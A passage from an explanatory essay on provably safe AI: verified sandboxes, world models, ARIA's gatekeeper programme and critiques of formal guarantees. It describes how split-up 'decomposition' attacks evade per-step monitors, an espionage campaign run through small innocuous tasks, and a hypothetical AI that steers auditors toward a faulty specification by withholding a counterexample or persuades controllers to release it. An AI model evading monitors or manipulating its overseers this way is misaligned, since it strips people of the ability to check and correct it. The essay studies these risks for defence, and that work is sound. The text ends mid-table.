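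The method also makes a more basic assumption, that an attacker can't affect how often the tools fail. The company can estimate a tool's failure rate by testing. If the tool makes no errors in 300 representative trials, for example, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. But those trials wouldn't represent the text sent by an agent trying to get private data past a classifier, because the agent could reword the data until the classifier missed it. A guarantee that depends on the classifier's error rate is therefore weaker than the proof of a payment limit, which uses havoc semantics and so holds whatever the agent writes.

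### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking steps

Experiments on language models show how much a check can miss if it judges each step alone. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks* (2025), Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues split harmful tasks into steps that looked harmless. The tasks involved answering questions, making images and using software tools. These attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. A small, cheap language model that monitored the steps cumulatively stopped 93% of the attacks.

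GPT-4o is an old model, so the 87% figure is weak evidence of how today's models would respond. The improvement from looking at the sequence is more informative because it doesn't require a more capable monitor.

Attackers have used this approach outside the laboratory. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The group presented parts of the work as small, innocent-looking tasks and succeeded against a few of the targets.

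It makes sense to use both a monitor and a proved cap. A monitor that stops 93% of attacks in an experiment can recognise some harmful plans that nobody wrote a rule about, but it will miss others, and an attacker can keep trying. A proved cap of 5,000 stops every payment that would exceed it, but doesn't prevent harms that the company didn't think to count.

Monitoring one system can miss a harmful task whose steps are split across several. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt divided harmful tasks between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that is less likely to refuse. The capable model handled the difficult but harmless parts, and the weaker one did the rest. Together, the models succeeded at tasks that neither did well alone. Monitoring only the capable model would have revealed only the harmless parts.

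### Combinations completed elsewhere

A verified sandbox can bound any total it records, but not one that accumulates elsewhere. The finance agent might stay within its cap of 5,000 while a purchasing agent, in its own sandbox, pays the same swindler another 5,000. One operator might receive the salary total for ten people and another the total for nine of them, and together they could subtract to find the tenth person's salary. In the Hartwell fraud, the agent's message was one step in a sequence that a person completed.

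The sandbox can cover some of these combinations if the company has all its agents report to one shared record. The payment cap then applies to the agents' combined spending, and the payroll system can check each question against those from every agent. This works for systems the company controls, but it doesn't cover a supplier's agent, a published budget, or what two employees say to each other.

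Software outside the sandbox can also complete a harmful combination. A sceptic of provably safe AI gives the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests and happens to set off an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. Engineers can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, or even that it does everything its specification requires. But to prove that it never sets off the bug, they would need a description of the server that includes the bug, which nobody has found. They could forbid the program from affecting anything at all, but that would make it useless.

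The objection distinguishes proving that a program resists attack, for which engineers must describe that program, from proving that it threatens nothing else, for which they must describe everything else it might affect. The containment theorem covers only events at the boundary, so it does not require the second description. If the policy permits those database requests, the proof holds even when the server fails and loses the company's accounts.

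Advocates of provably safe AI reply that the database should be verified as well. They aim to make software, hardware and other infrastructure provably resistant to AI attacks, using AI systems to write most of the proofs. Even an untrusted AI could design the new database, as long as a proof checker accepted its proof. If the proof covers every sequence of requests, no sequence can make the database violate its specification, whatever the agent's intentions.

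This is a good answer for the finance office's own database, and it is becoming more practical as verification gets cheaper. In the meantime, the company could limit the interface to, say, ten fixed forms of request.

For the rest of the internet, the reply is more a goal than a present defence. An agent with open network access can reach old servers that nobody has verified and the company can't replace. Verified software can also fail because of the hardware beneath it. On some memory chips, repeatedly accessing certain locations can change data stored nearby, so a program may alter data it has no permission to write. Advocates propose modelling the chips' physics and rewriting programs so that they provably avoid the dangerous access patterns.

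Verifying the database also doesn't prevent inference. A correct database would still return both salary totals, 600,000 and 530,000, because they are the right answers to the agent's questions.

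## Can a model of the world extend the guarantee to outcomes?

A proof about the boundary can support a claim about outcomes if someone adds a mathematical description of what happens outside the sandbox. Suppose a clinic has a battery that keeps it running during power cuts, and an AI earns money by trading the stored electricity with the grid. A verified sandbox blocks any sale that would leave less than 40 kilowatt-hours in the battery. This limit on sales is a boundary property, while the outcome the clinic wants is never to lose power.

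Three further assumptions connect the two. The clinic uses at most 10 kilowatt-hours an hour, power cuts last at most four hours, and the battery always recharges to at least 40 kilowatt-hours between cuts. A power cut then uses at most 4 × 10 = 40 kilowatt-hours, so the clinic never loses power. These assumptions form a small world model. The conclusion follows only if they are true, and the sandbox can't establish any of them.

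### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system by four mathematical objects:

- The policy π is the rule by which the AI chooses each action, given everything it has observed and done.
- The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI observes. Using a set allows for ignorance, such as a chance of a power cut tomorrow somewhere between 1% and 3%.
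- The safety specification ψ assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each policy and world model, for example the probability that the clinic loses power.
- The verifier V calculates or estimates that number.

The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls within a permitted range, such as below 0.0001. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set the acceptable risk, ideally through collective deliberation. They also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

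They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Bottom of the scale | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | Level 3: models of cause and effect, fully audited by human experts | No model needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | None | Level 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | A complete formal account of everything people might want, in every context |
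| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 5: automated tests that use the system's internal states to look for failures | A sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 9, people no longer need to be able to read the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this level sufficient for formal proofs, because people can read the few hundred lines of the program that checks them.

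The finance office's payment proof scores well on two of these scales. It holds in any world where its assumptions about the computer are true, and its verifier rules out violations completely. But its specification covers only payment limits and approved payees. A proof that nobody loses money to fraud would score higher on the specification scale but lower on the world-model scale, because it would depend on a model of the world.

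In one system, engineers might model a sensor rigorously and the people around it much more loosely, for example as a set of possible behaviours. For systems too complex to model by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a program that people can inspect. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their own models from experience, in a form that engineers can analyse formally and whose error they can measure. This is still mostly a research agenda built on smaller results.

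### Harm that would not have happened otherwise

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, has a £59 million programme based on these ideas. Its founding document, by Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a safety specification. With the notation slightly simplified, it is

E_ω∼Ω [ ∃*v* ∈ *V*: Harmed(*v*) in World(AI, ω) and not Harmed(*v*) in World(nothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴.

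Each part has a simple meaning:

- ω is one way of settling everything the model leaves uncertain, such as which invoices are forged. Ω describes how likely each possibility is.
- *V* is the set of people or organisations the specification protects, and ∃*v* means "there is at least one of them such that".
- World(AI, ω) is what happens with the AI in control, and World(nothing, ω) is what happens if the AI does nothing, with the same uncertainties settled the same way.
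- E is the average over all possibilities. The statement in brackets counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, so its average is the probability that it is true.

The probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below one in ten thousand.

For the finance office, let *V* contain the company and its genuine suppliers, and let "harmed" mean losing money to fraud or going unpaid. Suppose that if the agent does nothing, the operator pays invoices from approved suppliers by hand and ignores those from unknown firms.

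| What happens with the agent | What would have happened otherwise | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recommends Hartwell, the operator approves it, and the company loses 480 | The operator ignores Hartwell's invoice | Yes |
| An approved supplier sends a false invoice, and the agent pays it | The operator pays it by hand | No |
| The agent notices a false invoice and doesn't pay it | The operator pays it by hand | No |
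| The agent overlooks a genuine invoice from an approved supplier | The operator pays it by hand | Yes |

The first row counts harm the agent causes by persuading the operator. Worst-case analysis of the operator couldn't separate this from harm the operator would have done anyway, so the verifier would still need a theory of how the agent's messages change what operators do.

The third row shows that the specification gives no credit for preventing harm. An agent that stopped a hundred frauds a year but caused one new fraud would fail, because the formula doesn't subtract the frauds it prevented from those it caused. The specification is therefore strict, perhaps too strict for uses where an imperfect AI would still save many lives.

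The result also depends on what "nothing" means. If the operator had relied on the agent for so long that nobody would pay invoices without it, the overlooked invoice in the last row would no longer count.

The company also has to choose the period the limit covers. If the limit of one in ten thousand applies separately to each day, the probability over a whole year could be as high as 365 in ten thousand, or 3.65%.

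### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple calls the system that would enforce such a specification a gatekeeper. AI does much of the work of building it, in four stages:

1. Copies of a leading AI model help people write the specification and the world model. One copy discusses risks and benefits with the people affected, and others work with scientists, research papers and data. Each proposes changes, and people review every change before it enters the shared record.
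2. Engineers train another copy to control the system in question, such as a power grid, in a way that is easy to verify.
3. Another copy searches for a proof that this controller meets the specification under every plausible starting condition.
4. A proof checker, itself formally verified, checks the proof. If it passes, people may decide to deploy the controller.

The AI models that talk to people are limited to roughly human ability, while those that search for proofs or control the system may be far more capable. This division is sensible because a proof checker can't be persuaded. Some risk of persuasion remains, though, since models well below superhuman ability have already outperformed expert human persuaders in experiments.

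If the agent may run arbitrary programs, a gatekeeper that blocks every dangerous one must also block some harmless ones. This follows from Rice's theorem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) adds that no finite list of banned programs can cover all the dangerous ones.

In the finance office, a refusal usually does little damage, because the money stays in the account. But a car at speed or a power grid under load can't simply stop while a verifier thinks. Dalrymple therefore suggests a backup controller, based on a design by Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.)

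In this design, the main controller proposes an action, and the backup controller extends it into a plan that ends somewhere safe. A checking program uses a model of the system to test whether the whole plan is safe. If the plan passes, the system carries out the first step and stores the rest. If the check fails or runs out of time, the system carries out the next step of the last plan that passed.

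Suppose a delivery robot is moving at 2 metres a second, 12 metres from a wall. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume it holds a constant speed during each second and can change that speed by at most 1 metre a second from one second to the next. Every plan ends with the robot slowing to a stop.

| Second | Proposed speed | Distance needed to carry out the proposal and stop | Result of the check | Actual speed | Distance left |
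|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | Safe | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 | Unsafe | 2, from the stored plan | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | Safe | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | Not calculated | Out of time | 2, from the stored plan | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Unsafe | 1, from the stored plan | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | Not calculated | Out of time | 0, from the stored plan | 1 |

Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that this always works if the checks are correct. The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe one, so it always has a safe plan to follow. The proof requires an accurate model of the system, in this case of how quickly the robot can slow down, but it doesn't require either controller to be reliable.

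A checker that rejected every proposal would also be safe, but the robot would never get anywhere. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem: if the main controller always proposes recoverable actions, and the backup controller and checker find a safe plan whenever one exists, the main controller keeps control throughout. In one case study, neural networks steered 15 F-16s across a circle, and two of the planes collided. With the checks added, the planes stayed 1,500 feet apart.

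Dalrymple's version is slightly weaker, because it requires only that the backup controller will very probably be able to recover. It also depends on having a safe state to return to. A robot can stop and a drone can land, but the equivalent is less clear for an agent that has already persuaded someone.

### Where the method is most likely to work

Dalrymple sets out criteria for the first applications. The main difficulty should be the number of components, not a lack of scientific understanding or good measurements. Small differences in starting conditions shouldn't make the result unpredictable. Existing methods should provide a baseline, and unreliability should be the reason people don't already use AI.

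Power grids fit well. Engineers understand how electricity flows and can measure it, but matching supply to demand becomes complicated with batteries and thousands of solar panels. Dalrymple's other candidates include supply chains, mobile-phone networks, clinical trials and aircraft control. He thinks reliability matters less in entertainment, media, advertising and sales than in business-critical uses like these.

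The finance office fits only partly. Matching invoices to orders and delivery records is a problem with many interacting parts, and Dalrymple's list includes combining business data that people now process by hand to avoid mistakes. But fraud is hard to measure, because the company never learns about the frauds that succeed completely, and fraudsters change their methods once the company learns to recognise them.

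Dalrymple and colleagues list eight examples that vary widely in difficulty. One of the easier ones is translating a program from one language into another. The specification requires that both versions do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain security flaws, while the world model covers only the program's inputs and what an attacker can do. One of the hardest is an AI that proposes ways to stabilise the climate, which would need a model of the climate under each proposed intervention.

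The medical example shows how easily a world model can leave out the effects an AI has through people. The AI diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments. The description of its world model covers the human body and environmental causes of disease but doesn't mention what doctors and patients do with the advice. A medically correct recommendation could still harm a patient who misunderstands it and takes twice the dose. The world model in the self-driving example, by contrast, explicitly includes the people around the car.

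### Safety from the laws of physics

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a more ambitious programme, in which AI systems, the chips that run them and dangerous equipment such as DNA synthesisers would all have proofs of safety. The hardware proofs would rest on models of physics. A chip would run only programs that came with a proof that they met the chip's rules. No AI could do what its hardware made provably impossible, just as no machine can break the law of conservation of energy.

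They expect the AI systems people deploy under this scheme will generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other AI tools would turn them into ordinary programs with proofs. Some abilities may be lost in the conversion. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that recognises their mother the way they do. It also describes building models soundly from physical laws as still challenging.

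Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only provable safety can guarantee control of a very capable AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every situation consistent with a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. If a safety property cannot be proved, then some situation consistent with the assumptions violates it, and a powerful hostile AI may well find and exploit that situation.

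The last step doesn't always follow, because the situation may be impossible. Suppose the clinic's world model leaves out the limit on how much electricity the clinic can use. Nobody can then prove that 40 kilowatt-hours will last four hours, because the model allows the clinic to use 50 in the first hour. If the clinic's wiring can't carry that much, the battery is still sufficient, and the proof fails because the model is incomplete, not because there is a weakness an AI could exploit.

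Tegmark and Omohundro partly answer this. They distinguish a world that happens to be safe from one that people have very good reason to believe is safe. They argue that a hostile AI could manipulate evidence and beliefs but can't make a false theorem true. This supports using proofs wherever they are available, but people must still judge whether a theorem's assumptions describe the real world, and an AI could try to influence that judgement.

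They expect advanced AI to be able to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so any small group with the power to cause a catastrophe becomes a target. They therefore propose moving decisions from people into secure hardware that acts only when precisely specified conditions hold. In the finance office, this would resemble a payment limit that no operator can change.

But someone has to be able to update the rules as circumstances change. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest controlling these updates with further rules, such as a voting procedure. Engineers could prove that a rule can't be changed without a majority vote, but not that the voters will decide wisely. To get a rule changed, an AI would then have to persuade a majority, which is probably harder than persuading one operator.

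### ARIA changes course

ARIA planned to fund a large team to train AI models for the gatekeeper workflow. It stopped the selection process in 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the abilities he had wanted to pay for would probably soon arrive anyway.

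Nora Ammann, who took over as programme director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The plan moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools that help AI agents and people write, check and review formal models and proofs.

Later results support the bet that specialised training is unnecessary. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that proved all 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate results, in four core modules of Iris, a framework for verifying software. The work took about 16 days, and a person only had to start it.

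The first application is now cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power grid, water systems and air traffic control, many of which now run over the internet. Ammann points to an earlier programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. *ARIA*, a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect, offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds a security product. A separate team will then attack the product using AI tools.

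This choice brings the programme closer to the verified sandbox. "No message passes the firewall unless the rules allow it" is a boundary property, and proving it requires a model of software and hardware but not of society. The part of the programme likely to produce results first therefore depends least on a world model. Ammann still aims to address outcomes. The tools should be able to express a limit on harm compared with an AI that does nothing, and energy, transport and medical devices remain possible later applications.

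Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. Dalrymple had hoped that rival developers would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and used a simple game to show when this would be rational. Two players each choose either the safe method or the mainstream one. Winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident scores 1, and a disastrous accident scores 0.

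| Your choice | Your expected score if the other player chooses safe | Your expected score if the other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by making the same choice as the other, so an agreement to use the safe method could hold once both believed in it. But these scores are based on three assumptions: the safe method takes ten years, it captures about 17% of mainstream AI's economic value in the meantime, and mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. If the safe method takes much longer, or players think the danger is much smaller, mainstream AI can become the better choice whatever the other player does. Faster AI progress also leaves less time to develop the safe method and persuade everyone that it works. Ammann's thesis focuses instead on making society more resilient, which doesn't require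 rivals to agree.

### Who audits the specification?

Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People have to check these carefully because a proof checker can't. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the distance between what users want and what a program does the "intent gap", and argues that translating intentions into checkable specifications is the key challenge for reliable AI-written software.

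People may not be very good at checking formal specifications. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, to judge whether specifications for an agent playing capture-the-flag on a grid would keep it safe and let it complete its task. They were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the specifications, which made them more accurate on valid ones and less accurate on faulty ones. They were about equally confident whether right or wrong, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

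No one argued for the rules in this experiment. In the gatekeeper workflow, however, AI models propose the changes and discuss them with their human reviewers. An auditor, like an operator, therefore reads an AI's output and decides what to allow.

Suppose an AI assistant proposes adding to the finance office's world model the assumption that at most 1 in 100,000 new payees approved by an operator is a swindler. The assistant supports this with a clear summary of the company's excellent record. If the company adds five payees a year, and this is the only route to fraud in the model, the chance of fraud in a year is at most 5 in 100,000. This is within the limit of 1 in 10,000, so the proof checker accepts the proof. But if the true rate is 1 in 100, the chance of approving at least one swindler in a year is about 4.9%.

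An operator who approves Hartwell exposes the company to one swindler, but an auditor who accepts the false assumption exposes it to every swindler an operator might approve. The company may also relax its other precautions because it has a proof. The auditor is therefore a more valuable target than the operator for a hostile AI or a person using one.

Auditors have some advantages over operators. They can take weeks over a decision, and several teams can examine the same document independently. They can also ask for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the AI. For example, if an assistant claims that a specification is too weak, it can produce a sequence of permitted payments that loses money, and a program can confirm that the specification allows those payments. Ammann's programme aims to build tools that show auditors hidden assumptions and counterexamples like this one.

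These tools work better for finding faults than for showing that none remain. An AI trying to get a faulty specification approved could supply twenty real counterexamples, help the auditor fix each one, and withhold another. The auditor would have good reason to think the review was thorough. A company can reduce this risk by having people write the most important assumptions themselves and by giving one audit team no access to the AI's explanations, though both slow the work down.

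Ammann hopes that a small team of people will eventually direct and audit the work of a much larger number of AI agents. This would make verification practical, but it would also create the kind of small, powerful group that Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to target. Ammann's thesis leaves open how much help people can safely take from AI in this work, because that depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is. The proof checker lets people accept proofs from an AI they don't trust, but it can't check the AI's advice about what to prove.

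## How wrong can the world model be before the guarantee fails?

A proof about outcomes applies to the real world only where the world model is right. The proof that the clinic would never lose power assumed that the clinic uses at most 10 kilowatt-hours an hour. If a new scanner raises that to 11, a four-hour power cut needs 44 kilowatt-hours, and the 40 in the battery run out about 22 minutes before the power returns. The sandbox still blocks every sale it should, and a proof checker would still accept the proof.

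### Small errors over many steps

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a simple case. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε. The property then holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The proof applies to any run in which the world does only what the model allows. If the chance that the world does something else is at most ε at each step, given that it hasn't done so earlier, then the proof covers the first n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

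| Chance of a model error at each step | Guarantee over 100 steps | Over 10,000 steps | Over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | Almost nothing |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

At 20 payments a day, the finance office makes 10,000 payments in about two years. To keep the total chance of a model error over that time below 1 in 10,000, it would need an ε of about 1 in 100 million per payment. Confirming that rate by experiment with 95% confidence would take about 300 million error-free trials.

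The percentages are lower limits, because many model errors do no harm. For example, if the model underestimates a genuine supplier's delivery time, nobody loses money to fraud.

The formula also assumes that ε holds at every step, whatever happened before. Suppose the model makes exactly one error in every run of 10,000 steps, at a random step. Before the run, each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one with the error. The chance of an error-free run is zero, but the formula gives 37%.

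Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running an AI system for a limited period and then verifying it again before it continues. Each proof is easier because it covers fewer steps, but errors still accumulate across periods. With an ε of 1 in 10,000, the guarantee falls back to 37% after a hundred periods of 100 steps each, unless someone uses the pauses to find and correct mistakes in the model.

### An agent that searches will find the errors

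Suppose the clinic's AI can choose among many schedules for selling electricity. Each would really leave 36 kilowatt-hours in the battery at the worst moment, 4 too few. The model's estimate for each schedule is off by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt-hour. A schedule passes the check only if the model overestimates the charge by at least 4 kilowatt-hours, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.

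The AI looks for a schedule that passes. If the errors for different schedules are independent, its chance of finding one depends on how many it examines:

| Schedules examined | Chance that at least one unsafe schedule passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 96% |

The model is equally accurate in every row. A clinic that tested it on schedules picked at random would measure an error rate of 3 in 100,000 and might use that as its ε. But the formula needs a rate that holds for the schedules the AI actually proposes, and in the last row the AI will almost certainly propose one that the model gets wrong.

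The AI doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen. Schedules that leave too little in the battery sell more electricity, so an AI seeking the most profitable schedule the check will accept has a reason to favour them. The clinic could limit how many schedules the AI may submit, but this wouldn't help if the AI had its own copy of the model, because it could search privately and submit only the most profitable one that passes.

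A more capable agent can search more widely, so the same world model supports a weaker guarantee as the agent improves. The containment theorem doesn't have this weakness because it covers every request, not only typical ones.

The effect is an instance of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose the finance office finds that nearly all of last year's fraudulent invoices were for at least 500. A limit of 500 would have stopped those, but once swindlers learn about the limit, they send invoices for 480.

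Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the law as a problem for safety specifications, which often use something measurable in place of harm. They warn that a specification may have to be very accurate to stay reliable when an AI is good at planning. One precaution they give is to use specifications that can be satisfied completely, so that the AI can stop trying to do better. "Leave at least 40 kilowatt-hours" meets this condition. But the clinic's AI is also trying to make money, and that goal has no stopping point unless the clinic sets one.

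### The case against world models

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification would not provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Nora Ammann answers this and other critiques in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson's main comparison is with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had formally checked that certain internal faults couldn't make the onboard software fail. They had no proof that the rover would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and by one analysis, software accounted for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%. Dickson expects guarantees for AI to be similarly limited, covering at best a rough approximation of the world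 for a short time.

Ammann replies that a rough model is enough if it allows for everything that might really happen. One of her examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The paddle's soft rubber was the hardest part to simulate, but a crude substitute made of three extra springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved how far the springs can differ from real rubber. The robot is therefore evidence that crude models can support good performance, but not that they can support a guarantee.

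Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to people would mean simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data about its starting point, and Google's map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Minds are even harder to model, because to prove that a chatbot's answer will misinform nobody, the modeller would have to know who will read it, where they will repeat it and what other people will make of it.

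Ammann proposes proving something narrower. To show that a virus can't infect people, she argues, it is enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair would let the virus in. This requires a model of a tiny patch of cell surface but no measurements of anybody's body. Because the model is conservative, the check would also reject some useful gene therapies. It covers only infection of human cells, so a virus that destroyed crops could pass.

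In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro explains that in the scheme he and Tegmark had in mind, a biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and the synthesis machine would provably make nothing else. They never expected the machine to work out which sequences are safe. Like the finance office's list of approved payees, the board's list replaces an outcome property with a boundary property, so the proof no longer needs a model of the human body. The board still has to judge each sequence, and an AI could try to influence the board.

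Dickson accepts that AI will get better at proving theorems, but expects it to help little with models and specifications before superintelligence arrives, when it would be too late. This now looks too pessimistic about the labour involved, since AI agents have proved thousands of lemmas with hardly any human help, and Ammann points to early systems that write world models as programs. But the harder part of the objection remains, because a proof checker can't test whether a model fits the world.

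Finally, Dickson argues that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine they have is the one the proof describes. Guarantees about physical machines would therefore need thorough and continuous inspection. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system. She adds that people would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware, so the cryptography reduces the need for inspection but doesn't remove it.

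### Does a world model only move the problem?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, argues that even a language model with only a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. The proposals he criticises avoid this difficulty because, like the verified sandbox, they put the proof outside the agent.

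He objects that world models move the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality, part of which nobody understands. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

Moving a problem can be worthwhile if it becomes easier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Similarly, a model of a power grid may be much simpler than the AI that controls it, and engineers can test the model against measurements. This may not hold in every domain.

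Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people can stay safe by using AI only to build verified tools. He expects ordinary machine learning to outperform such tools at some tasks. He notes that a few lines of code can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. He still wants verification to be part of a broader set of safety methods.

More generally, defenders of world models reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that might be false. A company that trusts its agent because it passed a thousand tests is assuming that future tasks will resemble those tests. The assumptions in a world model are at least explicit, so other people can challenge them. That is an advantage, but writing an assumption down doesn't make it more likely to be correct.

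Engineering offers better evidence that models don't have to be complete to be very useful. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while later bridges, designed with better theory, failed at a rate below 0.4% per decade. Omohundro adds that chip designers get reliable chips by following design rules based on simplified models.

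Bridge designers want their bridges to stand. A designer who wanted a bridge to fall could follow every rule and look for a weakness the rules had missed. The engineering record mostly comes from settings where nobody is searching for the model's errors, so it is weaker evidence about a world model that a capable agent must get its plans past.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible, because the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that predicts the world well enough to carry out complicated plans reliably. This shows less than it seems to, since an attacker needs to understand only one route to harm, while a proof has to cover every route the specification rules out. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can inspect.

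Some readers complained that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than his opponents make. In a comment on the essay, Martinez Suñe points out that a guaranteed safe AI system doesn't need a failure rate of zero, because its specification can limit the probability of harm. The complaint is fair when applied to Dalrymple and colleagues, but Tegmark and Omohundro, whom Dickson also criticises, more often describe things as provably impossible.

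Dickson replies that even a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would be too high for a machine that malicious people will try to misuse. Such people would keep trying, and even a small chance of success adds up over many attempts. But for a clinic's battery, where nobody is trying to cause a power cut, a proved limit of 1% a year might be well worth having.

### When the model has to include a person

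Most of these replies are less convincing when the model has to predict how an operator will respond to an agent's messages.

A conservative model of the operator either includes every possible behaviour, which leads back to the worst-case calculation, or excludes some, which requires a claim about psychology.

Evidence from engineering is a poor guide here because the chance that an operator approves Hartwell Cleaning depends on what the agent writes, whereas a steel beam supports the same weight whoever designed the bridge. An error rate measured with one agent may therefore not hold for its successor.

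The argument that dangerous AI implies accurate models fails here too. Training can make an AI persuasive even if no one, including its developers, has a theory of why its messages work. People could then face the danger without the model they would need to prove anything about it.

A narrower property can still be proved if it doesn't depend on the operator's judgement. Proving that no operator can raise the limit above 5,000, for example, doesn't require a model of anyone's mind, but proving that no operator ever approves a swindler does, even though it looks just as simple.

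Some researchers therefore don't try to model the person. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a serious but difficult-to-model risk that a question-answering AI will persuade its controllers to release it. The paper assumes instead that the AI wants to escape and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead to its release. This assumption may be too pessimistic about people, but a design that is safe under it doesn't depend on a measured rate of persuasion. The paper mentions informal experiments in which a person playing the AI persuaded another playing its supervisor surprisingly often.

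### Proofs that allow for several models

When a model is useful but uncertain, engineers can include the uncertainty in the proof, most simply by proving the property for every model in a set. If the clinic isn't sure how much electricity it will use, it can consider models in which it uses at most 8, 10 or 12 kilowatt-hours an hour. During a four-hour power cut, it would then use at most 32, 40 or 48 kilowatt-hours, so a reserve of 48 kilowatt-hours is enough in all three models.

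This leaves the clinic with 8 fewer kilowatt-hours to sell, but the proof still holds with the new scanner, which raised consumption to 11. It would not hold if an MRI machine raised consumption to 13, because no model in the set allows for that much.

If the set of world models contains a correct one, searching for errors in the others doesn't help the AI, because a schedule has to pass under every model, including the correct one. The difficulty is choosing a set wide enough to contain a correct model and narrow enough to let useful schedules pass.

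### Letting the evidence choose the models

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses data to decide which world models to take seriously, so nobody has to choose them by hand. It considers a set of models, one of which is correct. If nobody knows which, the only way to be sure of not underestimating a danger is to use the highest estimate of harm from any model in the set. But a model that fits the evidence badly should be given less weight.

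In Bayesian statistics, each theory starts with a weight, called its prior. As data arrive, the statistician multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory gave to those data, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose the finance office is considering a payment to a new supplier, and its data have led to these weights:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of fraud under the theory | Weight × chance |
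|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all new suppliers are honest | 0.90 | 1% | 0.009 |
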